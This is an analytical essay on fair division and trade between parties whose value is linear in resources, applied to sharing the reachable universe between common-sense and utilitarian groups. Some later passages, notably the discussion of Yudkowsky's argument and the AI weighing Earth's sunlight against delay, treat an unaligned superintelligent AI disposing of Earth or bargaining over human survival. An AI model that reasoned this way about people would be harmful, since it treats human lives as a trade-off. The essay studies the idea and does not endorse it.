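# Gains from dividing resources when agents value different places, kinds of matter or times

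## What does it mean to gain from a division without diminishing returns?

Much of economics concerns exchanges that leave both sides better off, and mathematicians study similar problems in the theory of fair division, such as how to split a cake or an inheritance. More recently, some philosophers and researchers have asked how groups with different aims might share the *affectable universe*, the part of the universe that something sent from Earth could still reach. The web essay *If the stars were given out today* puts this at roughly 20 billion galaxies, using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord.

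The standard explanation of why both sides gain from sharing is that each cares less about the second half of the prize than about the first. But some parties might value twice as many galaxies exactly twice as much, however many they already have, and the standard explanation gives two such parties almost no reason to share. They can still both gain from sharing if they care most about different parts of what they are dividing.

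### One resource

A party's *utility* for an outcome measures how much the party wants it, on a scale where the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A party has *linear value* if doubling a bundle of resources doubles its worth to the party, however much the party already holds. A *winner-take-all contest* is a conflict that leaves one party in control of everything and the other with nothing.

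Suppose two evenly matched parties compete for the whole of a uniform resource, which each values at 1. The contest gives each party a one-half chance of 1 and a one-half chance of 0, so it is worth ½. Without diminishing returns, half of the resource for certain is also worth ½, so neither party has any reason to prefer it to the contest. The same holds at other odds, since with a chance *p* of winning, the contest and a guaranteed share of *p* are both worth *p*. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, says that for the purposes of analysis, one can pretend that each faction in such a contest already controls a miniature universe, sized in proportion to its chance of winning.

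In this case, the two sides gain from peace only what the fight would have destroyed. If fighting destroys a tenth of the resource, each side can expect 45% of the resource from a fight, and any certain split between 45–55 and 55–45 is better for both. If it destroys a thousandth, they have only a thousandth of the resource to gain between them by settling. Tomasik gives the example of two equally strong bull seals disputing a harem of 100 cows. They could take 50 each without fighting, but their only gain would be avoiding injury.

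*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a human version. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, to influence the same bill in opposite directions. An onlooker persuades them to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Both think the world is better for it, although the bill's chances are about the same as if they had made their original donations. The gain comes entirely from money they would otherwise have spent cancelling each other out.

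Diminishing returns are the usual reason a division beats this benchmark. If utility rises with the square root of the amount held, half of the resource is worth about 0.71, well above the 0.5 expected from the gamble. The extreme case is *satiable value*, which a party achieves almost fully with a small amount of resources. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for the rest of the cosmos. A deal that secures the copy is worth nearly everything to her, however poor her chances of outright victory, and she wants it for the same reason people buy insurance. Returns can also increase. Someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the maximum from half of the matter, and so would prefer the gamble. Linear value is the borderline case, in which a party is indifferent between the division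 and the gamble.

The borderline case of linear value may matter more than it first appears to. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that as people become millions of times richer, they will satisfy the wants that are quickly satiated and spend most of their resources on those with the most slowly diminishing returns. These wants need not be noble. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds a selection effect, in which parties with linear value would more readily give up secure resources near Earth for larger but riskier ones far away, and so might end up holding most resources. Both arguments are conjectures about a very remote economy, but they are reason enough not to rest the whole case for sharing on satiation.

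### Several resources

*On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting* (Jankó, Joó et al., 2023) opens with two siblings who inherit an estate. One part is fertile, and the other is barren but promising for coal. One sibling farms and the other owns a coal factory. If the farmer takes the fertile part and the factory owner takes the barren part, each believes they have received more than half of the estate's value.

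Some invented numbers show why this gain doesn't require diminishing returns. A party's *resource weights* are the shares of its total possible value that it attaches to each part of the resources, so they add up to 1. Suppose the farmer's weights are 0.8 for the arable land and 0.2 for the coal land, and the factory owner's are 0.3 and 0.7. A fraction *x* of the arable land and *y* of the coal land is worth 0.8*x* + 0.2*y* to the farmer. This value is linear, so doubling both fractions doubles it. The factory owner's value is linear too.

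| Outcome | Worth to the farmer | Worth to the factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for the whole estate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of each parcel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arable land to the farmer, coal land to the factory owner | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Coal land to the farmer, arable land to the factory owner | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The *division gain* is what a party gets from a well-chosen split beyond what it gets from the same fraction of every resource. Here it is 0.3 for the farmer and 0.2 for the factory owner. (The comparison does not show that the farmer did better. Each party's numbers are fractions of its own maximum, and nothing in the argument requires a common scale.)

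The gain builds up through small swaps. Each sibling starts with half of each parcel. The farmer trades a tenth of the coal land for a tenth of the arable land, losing 0.02 and gaining 0.08, while the factory owner loses 0.03 and gains 0.07. Without diminishing returns, the next swap gives each of them the same gain, so they continue until the farmer has no coal land left to trade.

Let *a* be the farmer's weight on arable land and *b* the factory owner's. Swapping *r* units of coal land for one unit of arable land helps the farmer if *r* is below *a*/(1 − *a*), and helps the factory owner if *r* is above *b*/(1 − *b*). With the weights above, any rate between 0.43 and 4 helps both. Such a rate exists whenever *a* is larger than *b*, and if *b* is larger, the parties can gain by swapping in the other direction. If the weights are equal, no swap helps both. These conditions don't depend on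 how much each party starts with, so a party with a 20 percent chance of winning a contest can start with a fifth of everything and trade in the same way.

This observation is older than the writing about galaxies. MacTutor's *Knaster* recounts that the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Bronisław Knaster and Stefan Banach began working on fair division during the Second World War. In a short 1948 paper, Steinhaus credited Knaster with observing that if partners value the parts of a cake differently, some division gives every one of them more than their due share. Steinhaus thought this disproved the common opinion that differing valuations make fair division harder.

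Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier gave a proof in 1961. It assumes that value is additive, meaning that a piece is worth the sum of its parts, and that the cake has no indivisible lumps. Jankó and colleagues report that if even two partners value the cake differently, everyone can get more than an equal share, however many partners there are. The theorem sets no minimum for the gain, which can be tiny if the weights barely differ. Additivity also excludes some parties whose value is linear in the sense defined above. If a party can use iron and energy only in fixed proportions, doubling both doubles its output, but no fixed set of weights describes its value.

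The shape of the pieces can matter too. Jankó and colleagues study the case where each partner must receive one connected piece. If two partners have equal claims and each puts some value on every stretch of the cake, both can get more than half by their own valuation only if they disagree about where the halfway point of value lies. Suppose the estate is a strip along a road, the farmer prizes the two ends, the factory owner prizes the middle, and both put the halfway point at the centre. Wherever they build a single fence, at least one of them gets half or less. If the farmer can have two separate pieces, two fences can give the farmer the ends and the factory owner the middle, so that both get more than half.

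### Telling weights from curvature

Ord draws the options open to two parties as points on a graph, with one party's valuation on each axis. The *frontier* is the set of options where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Gambles between two outcomes can also be plotted, and for risk-neutral parties they lie on the straight line joining those outcomes.

With one resource and linear value, the frontier is that straight line, running from total victory for one side to total victory for the other, so dividing can't beat gambling. For the two siblings, the frontier bends outwards. It starts where the farmer owns everything (1 and 0), passes through the sensible split (0.8 and 0.7), and ends where the factory owner owns everything (0 and 1). Each sibling's valuation is linear, and the bend comes from the order in which the parcels change hands, because the farmer gives up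 the land that matters least for farming first.

This kind of gain is easily confused with a gain from diminishing returns. Tomasik's leading example is a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If the two sides have even odds in a winner-take-all contest, each expects 50 out of 100. Tomasik imagines a compromise that removes 60 percent of the suffering animals, beginning with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. He guesses that each side might then get 60, and he attributes the improvement to diminishing returns to control, because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first.

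But the farmer also satisfies the most important concern first. The half of the estate that the farmer values more brings 0.8, and the other half brings 0.2. So part of Tomasik's gain comes from the weights each side gives to different things, and would survive if both sides were strictly linear. Another part comes from true satiation, since the compromise keeps a few copies of everything for ecologists who care more about diversity than numbers. A third part comes from lifelike robots and simulated animals that do not suffer, which serve both sides.

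*Stratified Utopia* runs into the same ambiguity. It describes a future in which everyday human values get the resources near Earth and more exotic values get the distant ones, and it treats everyday values as both quick to saturate and attached to what is near. Its evidence of saturation is introspective. When the author imagines that the universe is ten times larger, the part of the author that values weekend parties feels no joy. We would expect this reaction from a satiable value, but also from a linear value with all of its weight on Earth, because enlarging the rest of the universe adds nothing on Earth. To tell the two apart, one would have to ask whether twice as much of the earthly good would be twice as good.

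A party can weight resources by time as well as by place. Its *discount rate* is how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. At 5 percent a year, a benefit fourteen years off counts for about half as much as the same benefit today. A party that discounts can still be linear, since two benefits fourteen years off count for exactly twice as much as one. Discounting shifts its weights towards resources available sooner.

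### Which differences would last

Tomasik applied the idea of unequal weights to a race to build advanced artificial intelligence whose winner would take the whole reachable universe. One faction wants flourishing minds, the other wants paperclips, and both are risk-neutral. Since the first mostly needs stars for energy and the second mostly needs planets for steel, they can trade stars for planets, and both can expect to get more of what they want than by gambling on the race.

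Two years later, Ord gave the name *moral trade* to a related idea, trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, a vegetarian might give more to the poor in return for a friend's giving up meat. Ord excludes exchanges that depend only on different needs, such as two charities swapping a car for a website redesign. Gains from division can be of either kind. A bargain over Earth is moral trade if a party cares about Earth because of what it believes to be valuable. If the party merely needs more iron than its neighbour does, the bargain is more like the charities' swap, though the gains are calculated in the same way.

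In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear parties would gain much. They think mutual gains are especially unlikely when the prevailing views are linear in resources and also don't discount the future, because the best use of resources on each view is probably so specific that no compromise could serve both. The example of the siblings shows that linearity alone doesn't prevent gains. The doubt is strongest for views that are also indifferent to place and time, since people who hold two such views may want the same galaxies, the ones that yield the most of whatever each wants to produce. Their weights would then be nearly equal, leaving little to gain from swaps.

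Much therefore depends on which differences in weights would last. Forethought notes that some ordinary reasons for trade may fade in a technologically advanced society. For example, investors trade partly because their predictions differ, and with superintelligent advisers they might disagree less often. Four other reasons would probably remain. Groups may value different natural resources, with some wanting rocky planets to live on and others wanting to preserve the most beautiful regions of the cosmos. They may value different locations, if some care especially about our own solar system and others are indifferent. They may have different time preferences, with some wanting tradeable goods soon, perhaps to benefit people now alive, and others content to wait. And they may have different attitudes to risks that no technology can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled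 a distant galaxy. The first three are differences in resource weights, and parties with strictly linear value can trade on all of them. The fourth is a difference in curvature, because in standard theory a party's attitude to risk is the curvature of its utility function.

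## How much can two parties gain when they weigh resources differently?

If two parties' value is linear in resources, their possible gain depends only on the weights each gives to the resources. These weights determine every division on the frontier and limit the parties' combined gain.

### The frontier as a sorted list

In the additive model, a party's value is the sum, over all resources, of its weight on each resource times the fraction of that resource it receives. Suppose the siblings' estate contains several parcels. Let *a*ᵢ be the farmer's weight on parcel *i*, *b*ᵢ the factory owner's weight on it, and *x*ᵢ the fraction that goes to the farmer. Then, with Σ meaning a sum over all the parcels,

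farmer's value = Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

factory owner's value = Σ *b*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)

The model leaves out resources that are worth more together than apart. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, defend this simplification on practical grounds. Fair-division websites such as Spliddit ask each heir to spread 1,000 points over the family heirlooms, and treat the points as fixed rates of exchange. Asking heirs to value every combination would be complex with six objects and hopeless with ten. Tens of thousands of people have used such sites despite the simplification.

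Suppose a survey now splits the arable land into river fields and hill fields, and the factory owner wants the hill fields for workers' housing.

| Parcel | Farmer's weight | Factory owner's weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| River fields | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Hill fields | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Coal land | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The table lists the parcels by the ratio of the farmer's weight to the factory owner's. Each point on the frontier comes from cutting this list at one place and giving the farmer everything above the cut and the factory owner everything below it. The cut may fall inside a parcel, which the siblings then share. As the cut moves down the list, the farmer's and factory owner's values go from 0 and 1 to 0.60 and 0.95, then to 0.80 and 0.70, and then to 1 and 0.

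Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, use swaps to prove that this works. Suppose the farmer holds some coal land while the factory owner holds some of the hill fields. Swapping between 0.36 and 1 unit of coal land for one unit of hill fields helps both, so their original division was not on the frontier. A swap like this exists whenever the farmer holds part of a parcel that is lower on the list than something the factory owner holds. Such swaps are impossible only when a single cut separates their holdings. If two parcels have the same ratio, their order doesn't matter, and the siblings can share both. *Tight Subsidy Bounds for Weighted Proportional Allocation of Mixed Manna* (2026) extends the result to lists that include burdens as well as goods.

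### The ceiling

A parcel adds most to the sum of the two siblings' values if it goes to whoever gives it more weight. The largest possible sum is therefore the sum of the larger weight on each parcel, which for the three parcels is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.70 = 1.55. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, and each sibling's weights add up to 1, so

largest sum = Σ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) = 1 + ½ Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

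This is 1 if the weights are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. In a winner-take-all contest that destroys nothing, the two expected values add up to 1, whatever the odds. The excess over 1 is therefore the most that the two division gains can add up to.

Two equally strong parties can therefore at most double what they expect from a contest, since each expects 0.5 and neither can get more than 1. Forethought finds the same limit for trade between two parties with linear value. With *n* equal parties the limit is *n*, so a hundred parties could each go from 0.01 to 1 if each wanted a different resource. But no kind of resource can add more than 1 to the sum of the parties' values, so the limit also cannot exceed the number of kinds. If a hundred parties have only two kinds to divide, they can at most double their average value. The parties can exceed these limits only if they also value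 what others do with their shares, because the same galaxy then counts towards more than one party's total.

The ceiling also depends on how finely one describes the resources. Before the survey, the estate had two parcels and a ceiling of 1.5. Splitting the arable land raised the ceiling to 1.55, because the factory owner turned out to be interested mostly in the hill fields. A finer description can never lower the ceiling. Elton, Hill and Kertz (1986), in *Optimal-Partitioning Inequalities for Nonatomic Probability Measures*, prove the related result that averaging the parties' valuations over larger pieces never raises the value a division can guarantee the worst-off party. A calculation that treats Earth as a single resource will therefore understate the gain if the parties care about different parts of Earth.

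### A hundred to one

*Stratified Utopia* has a numerical example with two kinds of resource. *Near resources* are those close to Earth and the present, and *far resources* are those in distant galaxies or the remote future. One party values all the near resources at 100 and all the far resources at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Everything together is worth 101 to each party, so an equal split of both kinds gives each 50.5. If each party instead takes all of the kind it prefers, each gets 100, which is 99 percent of the maximum and 1.98 times the value of the equal split.

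The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and much weaker preferences would give most of the same gain. If the parties have opposite preferences of *r* to 1, specialising gives each of them *r*/(*r* + 1) of its maximum. At 3 to 1, each gets 0.75, compared with 0.5 from equal halves, which is half of the largest possible gain. At 10 to 1, each gets 0.91. Raising the ratio from 100 to a million adds less than one percentage point.

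The direction of the preferences matters far more. Suppose both parties prefer near resources, one at 100 to 1 and the other at 10 to 1. Their ratios differ by a factor of ten, but the ceiling is only 1.08, because each party places at least nine-tenths of its weight on near resources.

### When one side is much weaker

Now suppose that the party that prefers near resources has only a 0.5 percent chance of winning a contest for everything. A fight is then worth 0.005 to this weaker side and 0.995 to the stronger. With the 100-to-1 weights, all the near resources are worth only 1/101, or 0.0099, to the stronger side. It can give up 50.5 percent of them, keep all the far resources, and still have 0.995, the same as from fighting. The weaker side values that share at 0.505 × 100/101, or 0.5, which is half the value of getting everything. If its chance of winning were 1 percent, the weaker side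 could have all the near resources, worth 0.99 to it, and the stronger side would still be very slightly better off than if it had fought.

This hundredfold gain is within the ceiling, since 0.5 and 0.995 add up to 1.495. Parties that start out equal can at most double what they have, but a party that starts with almost nothing can gain by a much larger factor.

How much the weaker side can get depends mostly on how little the stronger side cares about the near resources. If the stronger side preferred far resources by only 10 to 1, it could give up only 5.5 percent of the near resources without ending up worse off, and the weaker side would get about 0.054. If instead the weaker side's preference for near resources fell to 10 to 1 and the stronger side's preference stayed at 100 to 1, the weaker side would still get 0.46.

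The stronger side has very little to gain from a deal. Even if it could hold the weaker side to 0.005, which is what a fight is worth to that side, its own value would rise only from 0.995 to 0.99995. This affects whether it would negotiate instead of fighting.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

Most frontiers contain many divisions that both sides prefer to a fight, so the parties still have to choose one. Two of the several rules for choosing start from each party's *fallback*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both parties the same proportion of the most that each could gain without pushing the other below its fallback.

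The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised *adjusted winner* for disputes such as divorces. The procedure does not take the parties' fallbacks into account. A mediator first gives each resource to the party with the higher weight on it. The party that is ahead then transfers resources to the other, starting with those where the ratio of the two weights is closest to 1, until both have the same fraction of their maximum. Aziz and colleagues prove that this makes the worse-off party's value as large as possible.

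A fourth rule, the *competitive rule*, imitates a market. It gives each party a budget and sets prices so that the parties' purchases exactly use up the resources. With equal budgets, the resulting division maximizes the product of the parties' total values, whereas Nash bargaining maximizes the product of their gains.

In the 100-to-1 example with equal power, all four rules give each side 100 out of 101. The rules give different results when the situation is less symmetrical. The table applies them to the contest where the underdog has a 0.5 percent chance of winning, and to the original two-parcel estate, where the farmer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the factory owner's are 0.3 and 0.7. For the competitive rule, the budgets match the chances of winning.

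| Rule | Farmer | Factory owner | Weaker side | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Nash | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Adjusted winner | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Competitive | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for the siblings. The Nash and competitive rules leave both parcels undivided. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves a sixteenth of the arable land to the factory owner, and adjusted winner moves an eleventh.

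The choice of rule matters a great deal for the unequal parties. The part of the frontier that both prefer to fighting is a straight line, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both fall at its midpoint, where each side gets half of its largest possible gain. Adjusted winner gives the weaker side all the near resources. The stronger side would refuse this division because it expects more from a fight. Adjusted winner suits parties with equal claims, such as a divorcing couple.

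The competitive rule gives the whole gain to the weaker side. The stronger side buys some of both resources, and a buyer with linear value does so only when prices are proportional to its weights. All the near resources therefore cost 1/101 of the combined budgets, and the weaker side's half a percent buys 50.5 percent of them. At these prices the stronger side gains nothing from trade. One side can also get the whole gain when budgets are equal. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, the competitive rule gives two parties utilities of 8 and 4, as happens if the first values each of two goods at 8 and the second values them at 2 and 4. The first party gets exactly half of its maximum, and the second gets two-thirds. Equalising the fractions, as the adjusted winner rule does, would give each of them four-sevenths. A party that owned 99.5 percent of everything would be unlikely to accept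 the competitive prices, since it could set its own.

All these rules depend on the parties' weights, and the parties may lie about them. Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite a proof that no reasonable rule can both reach the frontier and always make honesty the best policy. Suppose the factory owner knows the farmer's weights and claims to have almost the same ones, 0.79 for the arable land and 0.21 for the coal land. Adjusted winner then gives the factory owner the coal land and 37 percent of the arable land. By the factory owner's true weights, this share is worth 0.81, compared with 0.73 under honest claims. The farmer's share drops to 0.50. The lie shifts gains from the farmer to the factory owner, but the result is still on the true frontier. Adjusted winner also guarantees an honest party at least half of the total value by its own valuation. Aziz and colleagues show that if the procedure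 breaks ties in a suitable way, there are always outcomes in which neither party can do better by changing its claims. These outcomes are on the true frontier, and their total value is at least three-quarters of what honest claims would have produced.

The competitive rule is less sensitive to small lies. The factory owner could exaggerate the value of the arable land until it equalled that of the coal land without changing the division. A bigger lie would still help the factory owner, who could again get about 0.81 by claiming 0.79 and 0.21.

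### When everyone can get more than a proportional share

Dubins and Spanier proved that everyone can get more than an equal share of a cake if at least two partners value it differently. In the additive model, this has a short proof. Let *n* parties each start with 1/*n* of every resource. Two parties whose weights differ trade until both have gained. Each then cuts a thin slice from everything it holds, and they divide the slices among the other parties. Together the two hold some of every resource, so each of the others receives something it values. If the slices are thin enough, the two keep part of their gain, and everyone ends up with more than 1/*n* of the total value by their own weights.

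The same argument works if the parties start with unequal shares. In *Fairer than Fair*, Jankó, Joó and colleagues (2026) credit the mathematician Julius Barbanel with a 1996 algorithm for that case. The algorithm requires as input a piece of the cake that two parties value differently.

Elton and colleagues established bounds on the gain 25 years after Dubins and Spanier. Let *M* be the ceiling, the sum of the largest weight any party places on each resource. They prove that some division gives every party at least 1/(*n* + 1 − *M*), and that no division gives the worst-off party more than *M*/*n*. For the siblings and their two parcels, *M* is 1.5, so the best possible result for the worse-off sibling lies between 0.67 and 0.75. Adjusted winner achieves this best result, 0.73. If *M* were 1.01, the range would be 0.5025 to 0.505. The guarantee is weak when many parties have similar weights.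 With a hundred parties and an *M* of 1.5, it gives each only half a percent more than an equal share. *Inequalities for α-optimal partitioning of a measurable space* (1988) gives similar bounds for parties with unequal claims.

Barbanel also studied a stricter standard, under which each party thinks it got more than 1/*n* and every other party got less. According to *How to cut a cake with a Gram matrix* (2017), Barbanel proved that such a division exists exactly when the valuations are linearly independent, meaning that no party's valuation is a weighted combination of the others'. Any difference between two parties' valuations is enough, but three parties can all disagree and still have no such division. Suppose one party's weights are the average of the other two's. The other two must each value that party's piece at less than a third, so that party must also value its own piece at less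 than a third, when the standard requires more.

A party with average weights can also do badly under the competitive rule. Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider a group in which one member likes all the goods equally and each of the others wants only one good, different for each. With three members and two goods, each specialist gets two-thirds of the good it wants. The flexible member gets a third of each good, which is no better than an equal split. Another division would give all three half of their maximum, but Bogomolnaia and colleagues think this too generous to the flexible member, because the specialists can reach two-thirds by trading only with each other. In a group of a hundred, each specialist would get 99 percent of the good it wants, and the flexible member would get 1 percent of every good.

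## What if one side cares about Earth and the other about distant galaxies?

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two groups dividing all of the universe that humanity can affect. Most people hold common-sense moral views and would regard a flourishing society by ordinary standards as close to the best possible future. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the sum of all wellbeing to be as large as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if the common-sense group builds its utopia in the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, each group gets a future almost as good as it could be by its own standards. Trade might bring this about even if one group were much smaller than the other.

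The common-sense group might be content with any galaxy. If so, its gain has nothing to do with location, even though this looks like a gain from caring about different places.

### Would another galaxy do?

If the common-sense group would trade the Milky Way for an equally good galaxy elsewhere, with everyone moved there instantly and free of charge, it has satiable value, and one galaxy is enough wherever it is. If it would refuse, it cares about the place. The table shows what several outcomes would be worth to the group in each case. The right-hand column assumes linear value within the Milky Way, so half of it is worth half as much as all of it.

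| Outcome for the common-sense group | Any galaxy will do | Only the Milky Way counts |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of everything or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half of every galaxy | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| The Milky Way and nothing else | Almost 1 | 1 |
| One other galaxy and nothing else | Almost 1 | 0 |

A satiable group already gets almost everything it wants from half of every galaxy. Taking the whole Milky Way instead adds nothing for it, so only the utilitarians gain, with their value rising from 0.5 to almost 1. If the group instead values only the Milky Way, giving it that galaxy and the utilitarians the rest doubles the value for both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate that a common-sense utopia achieves most of the possible value, so one side in their example is satiable.

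Gains from satiation can disappear as people get richer and their remaining wants become closer to linear. Forethought therefore notes that a bargain struck today might satisfy many people more easily than one struck later. An attachment to a place doesn't change in this way, because someone who cares only about Earth has no use for another galaxy, however rich they become.

For a party with linear value, though, the attachment has to be extreme. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a party that values the Milky Way 100 times as much as any other galaxy still gives it only one 200-millionth of the total weight. To give it half the weight, the party would have to value it as much as all the other galaxies combined. The 100-to-1 preference in the previous section compared all near resources with all far ones. If the near resources are the Milky Way, that preference means valuing it two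 trillion times as much as a typical galaxy. Refusing to accept any substitute for home would produce such a ratio, but ordinary fondness for it would not.

Sacred sites are the clearest case of people refusing a substitute. *Stratified Utopia* argues that neither a simulation nor an equivalent site elsewhere could satisfy the people who revere Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges. These believers could easily reach a deal with someone who wants distant galaxies, but would find it much harder to reach one with each other. If two religions put all their weight on the same site in Jerusalem, the sum of their values can't exceed 1, even with 20 billion galaxies added to the negotiation.

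Whether someone would trade Earth's biosphere for a distant one depends on what they value in it. Someone who thinks rainforest is good wherever it grows should accept a distant planet stocked with the same species, and might prefer ten such planets to one Earth. Someone who values this particular biosphere, with its history of about four billion years, would refuse. Both might support the same conservation law today, when no one can offer them the trade.

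People alive now mostly care about themselves and each other, and many would presumably move to a distant galaxy if the move were instant and everyone they loved came too. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away, so its resources can't help anyone on Earth for millions of years. Existing people's interests therefore resemble a preference for nearby resources, but the reason is that distant ones take too long to reach. Satisfying these interests also takes few resources, unless people want to live for as long as resources allow.

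### What the near share costs

A linear party that is indifferent to place gives each region a weight equal to its share of all resources. *If the stars were given out today* assumes 100 billion stars in each galaxy, which makes 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with a radius of 6,371 kilometres, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius of about 150 million kilometres, so Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

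Delay also reduces what can be reached, because the universe is expanding. Something that leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year and, because volume depends on the cube of distance, shrinks the volume within reach by about one part in 5.5 billion, which amounts to three or four galaxies.

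| What the party gives up | Share of all stars within reach |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| All the light of the Sun | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year's delay in setting out | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These figures are rough but good enough to show the scale. They treat every star as equal to the Sun and count only the galaxies lost to a delay, not the fuel that stars burn during that delay. The utilitarians in Forethought's example would lose as much from a delay of about 100 days as from giving up the Milky Way. If fighting over the galaxy would delay them longer than that, they would do better to give it up, even if they were certain to win.

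The table also supports the claim that a very small group could strike this bargain. A side that values resources linearly and doesn't care where they are would give up the Milky Way to avoid a contest if its opponent had more than a 1 in 20 billion chance of winning everything. If eight billion people each had an equal chance of winning, one person's chance would be more than twice that.

Most reachable galaxies are useless to someone who cares only about Earth, even as a source of supplies. A probe that has to come back can travel outward only half of the 16.5 billion light years that a one-way probe could cover. Galaxies within half the distance fill an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could never send anything home.

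However, an AI that leaves Earth alone still gives up something, even if it is very little. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2024 against the suggestion that a vastly superhuman AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He argued that someone with $170 billion will not give you $77 just because it is a tiny part of their fortune. That $77 is the same fraction of the fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light.

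If the AI has linear value and no concern for people, the argument is correct. Such an AI gives up even a small amount only in return for something it values at least as much. Hope for Earth therefore depends on the AI having some concern for people, or on people having something to trade.

A very small amount of concern could be enough. An AI that controlled only the solar system would spare Earth's sunlight if it put more than 4.5 parts in ten billion of its weight on doing so, and an AI with access to other galaxies would need far less. But the AI would have to care about the people who exist and want them to live roughly as they wish. An AI that cared slightly about human-like minds in general might prefer to use the same sunlight for minds it designed itself.

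Yudkowsky's argument is about people who no longer have any power, whereas the groups in Forethought's example still have some when they negotiate. Trade is possible if people still have some chance of winning or can cause a delay. The AI would lose about 11,500 stars from a one-second delay, so it might give up a solar system to avoid even a weak threat of resistance. But if sparing Earth would slow the launch of the first probes, the AI would lose much more than sunlight, which would give it a stronger reason not to spare Earth.

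### Shells around Earth

*Stratified Utopia* extends the division from two regions to many by describing a cosmos arranged in shells around Earth. The innermost shell is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still have ordinary jobs and go to parties at the weekend. Further out, institutions improve, lives last for centuries, material scarcity ends and people redesign their bodies. Beyond these are virtual worlds and minds that are not human in any meaningful sense. The outermost shells contain whatever arrangement of matter best satisfies some highly refined value, possibly with no one there to experience it.

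The arrangement resembles the sorted list of parcels in the previous section, ordered by distance from Earth. Agents with everyday values get the inner shells, and those with exotic values get the outer ones. The essay gives this outcome a probability of about 5 percent and bases the case on four premises. If the premises were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 47 percent.

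The first premise is that resources go to whoever values them most. The essay argues that quite different processes would have this result. In a market, people with everyday values would sell distant galaxies for guarantees about Earth. A negotiation, an autocrat who held both kinds of value, or an AI that carried out what humanity would want on reflection would produce the same division. The essay even includes war, because it expects each side to exhaust its forces defending the resources it cared about. That may be true of a war fought region by region, but not of a winner-take-all contest, in which the winner gets both Earth and the distant galaxies.

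The second premise is that everyday and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation takes place. One value system might instead dominate all the others, or an AI with an alien goal such as making paperclips might compete for the stars. Other civilisations might also get there first. The essay uses the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations to estimate that humanity might control only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and raises the concern that this could be too few to satisfy everyday values. That concern seems misplaced if one galaxy or less would satisfy them. Even with 100,000 galaxies to divide, the other side would lose only a hundred-thousandth of the total by giving up the Milky Way. The argument also doesn't need comparable influence, because a party that wants so little can get it with very little power if the parties bargain.

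The third premise, that people with everyday values will still want nearby resources, is more open to doubt. According to the essay, some of these values will probably resist change. A parent who wants to protect a family, for example, would reject any process of reflection that weakened that wish. But someone with modest wants might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI would then compete for galaxies its owner had no use for. Long conversations with superintelligent advisers might also persuade people that physics gives no special status to "here" and "now".

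Competition for status could also undermine this division, because someone who wants to outrank their neighbours would always want another galaxy. The essay argues that people display wealth through the price of their possessions rather than their weight, and that resources near Earth would be the scarce and expensive ones. This is plausible for rivalry between people on Earth, but the argument is weaker if they start comparing how many galaxies they own.

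The premise that one side cares mainly about Earth is more fragile than the essay suggests, because there are 20 billion galaxies. If an everyday value came to grow in proportion to resources, even a thousandfold preference for home would leave almost all of its weight on distant galaxies, and most of the gain from dividing resources would vanish. A large gain therefore requires an attachment to Earth that either can be satisfied with limited resources or is close to absolute.

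The fourth premise is that the division lasts. The essay cites binding agreements and the possibility that defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one as reasons for optimism. If attack turned out to be easier, a side that began to care about the other's territory could take it.

The essay also considers a division by time, in which everyday values control everything for the first million years and exotic values take over afterwards. It argues that a division by place is better, because under a division by time Earth's inhabitants and sacred sites would eventually be converted into something else. Caring about what is near in space is therefore different from caring about what is near in time. A person may place great weight on a location without discounting the future, caring about what happens in Jerusalem a billion years from now and not at all about Andromeda.

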